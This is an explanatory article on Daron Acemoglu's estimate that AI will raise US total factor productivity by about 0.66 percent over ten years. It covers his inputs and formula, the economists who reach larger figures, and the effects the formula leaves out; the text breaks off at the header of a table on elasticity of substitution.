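# Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and its estimate of AI's productivity gain

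## How Acemoglu arrives at a 0.66 percent gain over ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 Nobel laureate, has made one of the lowest prominent estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) calculated that AI would raise the total factor productivity of the US economy by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, or about 0.064 percent a year. He argued that even this was probably too high. Economists who expect more from AI have since disputed both the inputs to the calculation and the formula that combined them.

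Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. Gross domestic product (GDP), which is total output, can grow simply because more people work or firms buy more equipment. Output per worker adjusts for the number of workers but not for their equipment, so it usually rises when a firm gives each clerk a better computer. TFP adjusts for both and rises only when output grows by more than the additional labour and capital can account for, so it is the closest of these measures to what people mean by technological progress. Acemoglu notes that commentators use "productivity" for both TFP and output per worker, so their forecasts often refer to different measures.

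Acemoglu was responding to much larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent, or about $7 trillion, and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute expected AI and other automation technologies to add between 1.5 and 3.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies. In the baseline scenario of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP doubled in ten years. An extra 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16 percent over a decade, so the gap between Goldman Sachs's estimate and Acemoglu's is far too wide for differences of definition to explain.

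Readers have often mistaken Acemoglu's number for an annual rate. When the first draft gave a figure of 0.71 percent, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that this meant 0.07 percent a year. He added that a gain of 0.71 percentage points would have been a plausible estimate.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

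The calculation uses a task-based model that Acemoglu had developed over several years with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, an economy makes one final good by completing many tasks. Labour does some of them and capital, which includes software and algorithms, does the others, depending on which has the advantage in each. A new technology changes which tasks labour and capital do and what each task costs.

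In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways. It can automate tasks that people do now. It can help people with tasks they keep, perhaps by handling a few subtasks so that they can specialise in the others, which Acemoglu calls task complementarity. It can make capital more productive in tasks that are already automated, and it can create new tasks. The 0.66 percent estimate covers only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to already automated tasks because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also leaves out AI's possible effect on scientific discovery because he does not expect large advances of that kind to affect the economy within ten years.

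Whether AI replaces or assists workers matters a great deal to them but less to aggregate productivity, since the task becomes cheaper to complete in both cases. Acemoglu can therefore treat the two cases together and estimate only how far costs fall and in how much of the economy. He combines these estimates using a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting due to the economist Charles Hulten.

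The reasoning behind the theorem is short. At given wages and capital costs, a rise in TFP is the same thing as a fall in the cost of producing a unit of the final good. Suppose that the cost of one task, task i, falls by a small percentage πᵢ. If producers went on using every task in the same quantities, their total bill would fall by πᵢ multiplied by that task's share of the bill, sᵢ. Because total spending on tasks equals the value of the final good, sᵢ is also the task's share of GDP. Adding up over all tasks gives

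TFP gain ≈ s₁π₁ + s₂π₂ + s₃π₃ + …

or, more compactly, the GDP share of the affected tasks multiplied by the average cost saving in them.

Producers will shift their mix of tasks toward whatever has become cheaper. The formula omits the extra gain from this shift, but the omission is negligible for small changes. In an efficient economy, producers had already chosen the cheapest mix before AI arrived, so moving a little spending from one task to another would have saved nothing at the old costs. Any gain from moving it now comes from the change in the mix multiplied by the change in costs, which is very small when both changes are small.

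Suppose an economy spends $100, with $10 going to writing documents and $90 to everything else, and AI cuts the cost of writing by 10 percent. The theorem gives a gain of 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent, because the same output now costs $99. If firms respond by using more writing, until it again takes a tenth of their spending, the cost of a unit of output falls by 1.05 percent, so reallocation adds 0.05 percentage points. The approximation fails when the change is large. If AI cut the cost of writing by 90 percent, the theorem would give a saving of 9 percent, but the same kind of reallocation would raise it to about 21 percent.

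### The four inputs

To use the formula, Acemoglu needed the share of GDP from tasks that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving in those tasks. No data set contained either, so he estimated each from two published figures.

The first input is the share of work that AI could affect. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would reduce the time a person needs for each task. A task that passes such a test is "exposed". Exposure measures technical potential, and Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when, or whether, employers would use it. They found that a language model alone could significantly speed up about 15 percent of all worker tasks, and that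 adding software built on such models would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent.

Acemoglu's figure from the same data is 20 percent. It differs because he used a finer index, in which GPT-4 estimated whether AI, allowing for future software, could do none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the activities in a task. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of its activities, and set all others to zero, including those at exactly half. He then grouped tasks into occupations, weighted each occupation by its share of US wages between 2019 and 2022, and treated the result as a share of GDP.

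The second input is the profitable share, the fraction of exposed tasks in which using AI would save more than it costs. Acemoglu set it at 23 percent, and of the four inputs it is the least suited to the use he makes of it. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision systems, which interpret images. The study illustrates its method with a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6 percent of their work checking the quality of ingredients, which a camera and a trained model could in principle do. In a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, that task costs about $14,000 annually, much less than building and maintaining the system, so the bakery would not automate it.

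Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison for 414 vision tasks across US businesses outside farming. They surveyed people who knew the jobs to learn how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy, and compared that cost with the wages that firms of different sizes pay for the task. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of all pay, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of that, because most firms are too small to recoup the cost. Even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering, the share reached only 49 percent, but it rose to 88 percent if one system could serve every employer in the country.

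Acemoglu extends the 23 percent from computer vision to every kind of AI. He calls this step "not an innocuous" one but defends it by arguing that no comparable estimate existed for the other kinds. He also treats the 23 percent as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years, whereas Svanberg and colleagues calculated it "at today's costs" and modelled falling costs separately. In their simulations, the profitable share passes half by 2026 if system costs halve every year, but is still below half in 2042 if costs fall by 10 percent a year.

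Whether language resembles vision in this respect is uncertain. Much of the expense in the vision study came from adapting a general model to one firm's needs. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article on the same finding, reports that 80 percent of vision tasks could technically be automated and attributes the drop to 23 percent to these customisation costs. Svanberg and colleagues expected their economic reasoning to carry over to language models, but also observed that language skills transfer between settings much better than visual ones and that firms often already hold large stores of text. Both differences would make adaptation cheaper and the profitable share higher.

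Much of the same team has since revised the vision estimate. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that a firm must automate a task completely or not at all. High accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so a firm may do best to buy a moderately accurate system and keep people for the remaining work. They found that work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating for a single firm, mostly through partial automation. The share was far larger if all firms could use a common system. The 11 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 23 percent, because the newer model includes tasks that AI does only in part. In both studies, the share worth automating depends on scale, which matters for language models because a few companies sell them widely.

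Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy that AI will affect within the decade: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent.

The third input, which Acemoglu took from experiments, is how much firms save in labour costs where they use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations, such as press releases and short reports designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and let a random half use ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT needed 40 percent less time on average, and evaluators scored its work 18 percent higher. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a company introducing an AI assistant for its customer support staff. Staff with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, with novices improving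 by 34 percent and experienced workers hardly at all.

Acemoglu averaged 40 and 14 percent to get 27 percent, without counting any change in quality. The 40 percent is a reduction in time, but the 14 percent is an increase in issues resolved per hour, which means about 12 percent less time on each. Using time for both would only slightly lower the average, to 26 percent, and the final estimate, to 0.64 percent. The small number of experiments is a more serious limitation. One of the two took place outside any workplace, and both tested early tools on tasks that suited them.

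The fourth input, labour's share of costs, converts savings on labour into savings on total cost. Exposed tasks also use offices, computers and other capital, and the experiments show only that people finish sooner. Acemoglu used US national accounts to calculate a labour share of 0.535 in the industries where exposed work takes place. The overall saving is then 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent.

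The theorem combines the two results:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

The approximation holds for changes this small. If firms kept the share of their spending on the affected tasks constant, as in the two-task example, reallocation would add about 0.05 of a percentage point. The estimate is low because of its inputs, and since the formula simply multiplies them, doubling any one of them doubles the estimate.

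Acemoglu also tried two versions with more generous assumptions. The first adds a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu left this result out of the baseline because the task was unusually well defined and Copilot's training had covered it extensively. Including it raises the average labour saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. The second version keeps the baseline savings but assumes that the processors that run AI become cheaper, which makes more tasks profitable to do with AI and also raises the gain to about 0.9 percent. He left this out of the baseline because cheaper processors do not reduce the other costs of an AI system, which would increasingly determine which tasks are profitable.

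### Why Acemoglu thinks the figure may be too high

The experiments measured savings in tasks that Acemoglu calls easy to learn, which have a clear measure of success and a simple route from action to result. Writing standard code is an example, because it is easy to check whether the code runs. Hard-to-learn tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *A new look at the economics of AI*, gives Acemoglu's example of diagnosing a persistent cough. The right course depends on many facts about the patient, and a doctor may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. AI has to learn such tasks mainly from records of what people did, and Acemoglu expects it to save less there.

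To put a number on this he sorted the exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues into the two groups and concluded that at most 73 percent were easy. For those he kept the saving of 27 percent. For the hard ones he assumed about a quarter of that, or 7 percent. The average labour saving becomes

0.73 × 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.07 = 0.216,

and multiplying by the labour share of 0.535 and the affected share of 0.046 gives a TFP gain of 0.53 percent.

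Acemoglu calls these assumptions speculative, and the 7 percent does not come from an experiment. The adjustment also matters less than discussions of the paper might suggest. The estimate would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing in hard tasks and 0.66 percent if it saved as much there as in easy ones. Using another value from the vision study for the profitable share would change the estimate much more. Separately, Acemoglu expects the cost to firms of reorganising themselves around AI to offset some of the gains in the early years.

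### From productivity to GDP, and to wages

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages investment, which increases the capital stock. Acemoglu's benchmark assumes that capital grows in proportion to TFP. He thought this reasonable because firms using generative AI did not seem to need large investments beyond what model developers spend. Under this assumption, GDP is 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years. If investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation technologies, the range becomes 1.4 to 1.56 percent. But the additional capital in this case has to come out of consumption, so Acemoglu reckons it raises measured GDP without adding to welfare.

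Acemoglu expects AI to raise wages only slightly and to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour. The tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly across demographic groups than those affected by earlier automation, so he predicts that AI will increase inequality less than earlier automation did. He thinks women with little education will probably lose real earnings.

### The versions of the paper

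Different figures circulate because Acemoglu revised the paper soon after releasing it. In the April 2024 draft, the TFP gain was 0.71 percent, or 0.55 percent after accounting for hard tasks. These figures became 0.66 and 0.53 percent in the version the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in May 2024, and they are the same in the version the journal *Economic Policy* published online in October 2024 and in its 2025 volume. Summaries such as Walsh's, which gives a productivity gain of "roughly 0.7%" and a GDP gain of about 1.1 percent with a maximum of 1.8, rely on the April draft.

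## Economists who use the same formula and get larger numbers

Several economists who expect more from AI have kept Acemoglu's formula and changed only its inputs. The formula calculates the gain to the economy by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. They object that Acemoglu relied mainly on studies of AI as it stood in 2022 and 2023 to forecast a decade in which the technology would keep getting better and cheaper.

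Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), searched the literature for low and high values of each input. Depending on the combination, AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their preferred values give 0.68 points a year, or 6.8 percent over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's figure. As a cross-check, they calculated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the US digital boom and 1.3 if it matched the electrification of Europe. That comparison assumes that AI ranks among the most successful technologies of the past century, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

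In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a larger model that reduces to nearly the same formula. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The paper has three scenarios for 2024 to the start of 2030, and the economists don't assign probabilities to them.

The table draws on *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs. Visitors can also enter their own values.

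| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of work | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that in which AI pays (for Korinek and colleagues, in which people use it) | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| The same fall in logarithms | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
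| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. Korinek and colleagues define a task as a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance as one performance of it. Their second input is the share of instances in which people use AI, while Acemoglu's is the share of exposed tasks in which using AI would be profitable. Their labour share converts a share of pay into a share of GDP, while Acemoglu's converts a saving on labour into a saving on total cost.

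The savings are easy to misread because economists express the same improvement in three ways. If a task costs 27 percent less, the same money buys 1/0.73 = 1.37 times as much of it, so output per unit of cost rises by 37 percent. Korinek and colleagues use logarithms, in which the improvement is 0.31. Their modest value of 0.30 is therefore slightly smaller than Acemoglu's 27 percent, although it looks larger. In the same units, the modest scenario is very close to Acemoglu's estimate, except that the gain arrives in six years instead of ten.

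### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, their profitable share 2.2 times, their savings 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. The formula multiplies these inputs, so the logarithms of the four ratios add up to the logarithm of the total gap. By that measure, exposure accounts for about 47 percent of the gap, the profitable share for 33 percent, savings for 17 percent and the labour share for 3 percent. The difference in labour share is hardly a disagreement, since Aghion and Bunel kept the 57 percent from Acemoglu's first draft, which he later revised.

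Exposure contributes most to the gap, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of it has the weakest support. They took their 60 percent figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated work by the human abilities it requires rather than task by task. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this figure is not a share of GDP but assume that the two are similar. Gmyrek and colleagues, whom they also cite, rated work task by task and found 18.5 percent exposure in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure.

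A broad definition of exposure also makes a high average saving less plausible, because the experiments behind the 40 percent figure used tasks that suited AI, and AI will probably save less in the tasks that a broader definition adds. With Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure, Aghion and Bunel's other inputs would give a gain of 2.3 percent over ten years.

Still, 20 percent may be too low for 2034. Korinek and colleagues start from a measure of how people already use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude. In late 2025 the average was 14 percent across all occupations and 22 percent in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The measure covers one company's models and gives only half weight to use that assists a worker, so it probably understates the reach of AI as a whole. For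 2030 they assume 20, 30 or 50 percent, which spans the range that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible.

### Whether using AI will pay

Aghion and Bunel object that holding the profitable share of exposed tasks at 23 percent for ten years amounts to assuming that AI systems will not get cheaper. The 23 percent figure comes from computer vision. They cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulations for vision, costs falling at about that rate would make roughly half of exposed tasks profitable within ten years, and costs halving every year would raise the share to about 80 percent. Aghion and Bunel add that AI has advanced faster in language than in vision, so even these projections could be too slow.

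Their argument treats the cost of computing as the whole cost of a system, but cheaper processors do little to reduce the cost of adapting a model to one firm. But language models need less adaptation than vision systems, and their developers can spread the cost of building them over millions of customers. The 23 percent is therefore probably too low for language models, even if computing prices stop falling. The size of the gap depends on what firms spend to connect a model to their own records and procedures, and a study of vision systems is a poor guide to that spending.

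Acemoglu and Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, also disagree about falling costs. Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), a report to investors, contains an interview with Acemoglu and a separate, more optimistic forecast by Briggs. Briggs expected AI to automate 25 percent of all work tasks and to raise US productivity by 9 percent and GDP by 6.1 percent over ten years. He conceded that automating many exposed tasks was not yet cost-effective, but argued that the potential savings were large and that new technologies usually become cheaper.

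In his interview, Acemoglu accepted that AI would improve and become cheaper, and said he and the bank's economists disagreed mostly about timing. He doubted that more data and computing power would improve it as quickly as the industry expected. He said twice as much text from Reddit might help a model chat but would not necessarily help a customer service worker fix a video connection. He also expected small organisations to adopt AI more slowly than large technology companies. Briggs's figure of 25 percent of tasks is more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, which explains most of the gap between their forecasts. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret because Briggs also counts new tasks and workers moving into other jobs, which the formula leaves out.

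In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) worked around the missing cost data by forecasting adoption directly. They assumed that AI would spread along an S-shaped curve, as slowly as electricity, as fast as mobile phones, or at the pace of computers and the internet. By 2034, between 30 and about 60 percent of US firms would use it in their core business. Using these adoption rates, a gain of 30 percent per task and separate exposure figures for each sector, they estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have less finance, software and professional services.

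Those figures are for output per worker, which rises by more than TFP. An earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), *Miracle or Myth?*, put the TFP gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. A later version raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract that the blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Even 0.25 points is nearly four times Acemoglu's annual figure.

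Two assumptions help explain why the 2025 estimates are so much higher. Filippucci and colleagues treat a firm that uses AI in its core business as using it in every exposed task. This is generous, since Korinek and colleagues put actual use in mid-2026 at only about 10 percent of the instances of affected tasks. The OECD economists also do not multiply the saving by labour's share of costs. They reason that an employee who finishes a report sooner also frees the desk and the computer, which saves capital as well as labour. Acemoglu counts only the wages. Dropping his labour share would raise his estimate from 0.66 to 1.24 percent without any change in what AI can do. The OECD's reasoning is persuasive where equipment would otherwise stand idle or go to another worker, but less so where a firm pays the same rent however quickly its staff work.

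### Whether old experiments understate the savings

Acemoglu supported his 27 percent average by citing expert reports that put the savings from industrial robots at about 30 percent of labour costs, and he saw reasons to expect less from AI. Aghion and Bunel got an average of 40 percent by including the programming experiment that he had left out of his baseline and by replacing the 14 percent gain in customer support with 25 percent, the level they read from the study's later months. Both averages are still based on early models.

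Estimates based on recent use are sometimes much larger. Anthropic researchers inferred a log gain of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, equivalent to a fall in cost of about 80 percent. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic's Economic Index applies Acemoglu's accounting to data on Claude's use and puts the effect at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. But people tend to use Claude for tasks where they expect it to help, so their conversations are a poor sample of all work exposed to AI. Korinek and colleagues give more weight to field trials and results from leading firms. They estimate a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45 in mid-2026, about a quarter of the estimate from conversations, and it reaches 0.80 only in their extreme scenario.

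An experiment at Yale tested more directly whether newer models save more time. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. Each did a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Some participants worked alone, and others had one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes, assigned at random. Merali paid $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

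For each year by which a model was newer, people finished about 8 percent faster. Across all models, people with AI earned 81 percent more per minute than those without, before bonuses. Merali then projected these results forward. If AI raises output per hour by 81 percent at the start, and the time per task falls by another 8 percent a year, output per hour after five years is 1.81/0.92⁵ = 2.75 times that of a person without AI. Merali used this gain of 175 percent as the average for the decade:

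0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 0.20,

or a 20 percent rise in US productivity.

Merali's projection depends on entering the rise in output where Acemoglu's formula needs the fall in cost, which can never exceed 100 percent. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 percent less time for each task, and with that figure the same multiplication gives about 7 percent. Measuring the gain in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, gives about 11 percent. Merali also assumed that AI would be profitable in every exposed task. A profitable share of 50 percent would halve either result. But a ten-year total should use the tenth year, not the fifth, and this would raise the 7 percent to about 9 percent.

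The starting point is also uncertain. Among the same participants, AI reduced the average time by about 100 to 140 seconds out of 27 minutes, too little to distinguish from chance. Both results can be true because pay per task was fixed, so a few people who finished very quickly could raise average earnings per minute a lot while barely changing average time. The 8 percent trend is uncertain too, because Merali entered the people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022. The trend therefore partly reflects the effect of having AI at all. When Merali compared AI users by the computing power behind their models, the effect on time was not statistically significant.

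The experiment may also understate what current AI can do. Participants used a plain chat window with few tools, and they gained little on tasks that required several steps in other software. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about AI agents, which carry out such steps themselves. It supports the view that savings grow as models improve, but it does not establish a growth rate reliable enough to extend over ten years.

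### Whether AI will save little in hard tasks

Acemoglu's lower estimate of 0.53 percent assumes that AI saves only 7 percent of labour costs in hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. Acemoglu argues that a model cannot easily identify the best doctors to learn from without a record of which ones were right, so its performance will tend toward the human average.

Merali's experiment offers some evidence against this. Its analytical tasks included writing reports and interpreting results, which have no simple test of success. People working alone scored 3.5 out of 7 on these tasks, while the strongest models scored above 6 without human help. In the Goldman Sachs interview, Acemoglu had argued that open-ended work offers no clear way to show that one model's output is twice as good as another's. Expert grades cannot show that either, but the grades for the models' unaided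 work rose steadily, by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power.

The people who worked with these models gained much less. They scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the best models often made the model's output worse. The larger savings may require firms to let AI complete tasks alone, which they will hesitate to do where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. Diagnosing a cough is also harder than a half-hour exercise whose instructions contain most of the relevant facts.

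Korinek rejects the division into easy and hard tasks. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he argues that difficulty is a continuous range, with no point at which AI must stop. Acemoglu's own paper includes a task that is hard in one respect and easy in another, which is predicting how a protein folds. The task has no simple route from action to result, but scientists can check the answer, and with enough computing power the AI system AlphaFold did better than people. Other hard tasks could become easier for AI to learn if someone finds a way to score the results.

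Even if Acemoglu is right about hard tasks, his adjustment would only reduce Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent to about 5.5.

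## Effects the formula leaves out

Some critics think no choice of inputs could fix Acemoglu's estimate, because his formula omits AI's largest effects. Cowen called the method "misleading altogether". The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out better performance in tasks that machines already do, new tasks and products, and faster science. Acemoglu gave reasons for each exclusion but accepted that some of these effects could be large. In a passage that MIT Sloan quotes, he wrote that his estimates would rise considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks or could "make new discoveries, such as new materials, new drugs or new services".

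### Better machines for tasks already automated

Acemoglu left out improvements to tasks that are already automated, on the grounds that generative AI mostly affects other tasks. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that this is true of chatbots and image generators but not of transformers, the neural networks behind them. Engineers also use transformers to train robots and detect credit card fraud. Tabarrok added that the second industrial revolution consisted mostly of making already mechanised processes cheaper, through electricity, machine tools and Bessemer steel.

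Historical evidence supports Tabarrok on the size of the effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a task-based model to divide past US productivity growth among its sources. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers had at theirs. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving quickly. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the TFP growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. These figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

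Their result weakens Acemoglu's reason for the exclusion. Even if generative AI starts with tasks that no machine did before, later models can do those tasks better and more cheaply. Acemoglu's saving of 27 percent includes none of that improvement. A forecaster could include it by using the saving expected in the tenth year, so this part of the objection concerns the formula's inputs rather than the formula itself. The estimate does omit improvements to robots and other existing machines, because Acemoglu's exposure data cover only what language models can do.

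### New tasks and products

A new task has no share of GDP before it exists, so the formula gives it a gain of zero, however valuable it turns out to be. Acemoglu accepted this for three reasons. New tasks are hard to measure, and the studies he used for exposure and profitability do not cover them. He also thought the industry was aiming at automation and at making money online, for example through search and advertising, rather than at new tasks. Finally, he argued that useful new tasks might require new institutions and regulation. He thought AI could create such tasks by giving electricians, teachers and other skilled workers reliable information that let them handle harder problems. But he said "I don't think we know those yet" when he asked where new tasks for people would come from in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

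Tabarrok found this odd, because Acemoglu's earlier work with the same model gave new tasks a central role in growth. Acemoglu concedes in the 2024 paper that new tasks can raise productivity more than savings on existing tasks do. Cowen also noticed that Acemoglu never argues that the gains from new tasks will be small. The estimate is low partly because it assumes no such gains.

Cowen compares AI with international trade, which benefits people partly by bringing them new goods. Before a good exists, its price is in effect infinite, so its arrival can be worth far more to buyers than a discount on something they already have, especially if it has no close substitutes. His example is Character.ai, where people talk with invented characters. Acemoglu's model has only one final good, so it cannot represent such a gain. The argument is more convincing for welfare than for TFP, since the enjoyment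 people get from a free chatbot barely appears in GDP.

Jones and Tonetti are also less sure than Cowen that new tasks raise output. New tasks help if they give producers more alternatives. But if production requires every task, each new one can hold up the rest, and Jones and Tonetti say adding tasks "could easily reduce output" in their model. They therefore treat inventions as better ways of doing permanent tasks, as when a GPS-guided tractor replaces an ox and plough.

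Cowen also expects AI to raise productivity the way trade does, by driving out the least productive firms. Hulten's theorem misses this effect because it assumes an efficient economy, in which moving workers from one firm to another gains nothing. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research in which leading firms are pulling further ahead of their competitors. A wide gap means that the economy could gain a lot if the weakest firms closed, and its persistence suggests that competition has not been driving out the weakest firms quickly.

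The only new tasks to which Acemoglu attached a number are harmful ones, such as manipulating people through social media and advertising. He supposed that this activity might come to 2 percent of GDP. To estimate the harm, he used an experiment on social media by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Students wanted about $53 on average to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. But they would have paid about $19 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many of them apparently used the platforms mainly to avoid being left out. Acemoglu inferred that every $53 of such activity lowers welfare by $19:

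0.02 × 19/53 = 0.0072,

or 0.72 percent. One passage of the paper has 0.072 percent, which is a misprint.

Tabarrok objected that Acemoglu offers no evidence that AI will do the same kind of harm as social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. Cowen doubted that people who make pictures with the image generator Midjourney wish it did not exist. He thinks they enjoy it. The calculation shows that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, but both the 2 percent and the comparison with social media are assumptions. If harmful activity worth 2 percent of GDP came on top of existing output, it would add more to GDP than all the savings in Acemoglu's benchmark, which raise it by 0.93 to 1.16 percent, and his estimate would then be too low as a forecast of measured growth.

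### Faster science

Acemoglu left scientific advances out of his estimate because he thought large ones unlikely within ten years, a period that ends in 2034. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites the solution as a sign that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. Acemoglu may still be right if he meant that AI's discoveries would not noticeably raise output by 2034, but if he meant that AI would make no major discoveries by then, the solution proved him wrong within about two years.

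AI is also speeding up research on AI itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff reviewed internal performance data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

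The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI's share of the acceleration is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half.

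In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough figure is ten times. On these assumptions, speeding up one part of research tenfold only doubles the rate of progress, because AI has not sped up the other parts nearly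 as much.

Such results may not raise TFP yet. A proof about fluid flow doesn't lower any costs until engineers find a use for it, and a new drug has to go through years of trials. Faster research at Anthropic raises productivity elsewhere only when other firms use the improved models. That gain would then appear in the formula as a larger share of affected tasks or a larger saving on each. EIG makes a related point that ideas in general do little for growth unless they spread beyond the leading firms.

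Some people expect automated AI research to overcome these delays by itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) open *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* with the argument that automated engineers could quickly solve whatever still prevented full automation, although robotics might take longer and regulation or social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

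The ten-year horizon matters a great deal. Cowen argued that if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's estimate would be literally defensible but still misleading. He also asked what counts as the science that the estimate excludes. If better software engineering does, the estimate leaves out something that AI was already improving in 2024.

### When savings are large

Even for existing tasks, Hulten's theorem is only a first-order approximation. It weights each task by its share of spending before AI arrives, and a large improvement changes that share. In the earlier example, an economy spends $10 of every $100 on writing. Suppose AI makes writing ten times as productive, so a document costs 90 percent less. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly producers shift towards whatever has become cheaper.

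| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on writing afterwards | Rise in total output |
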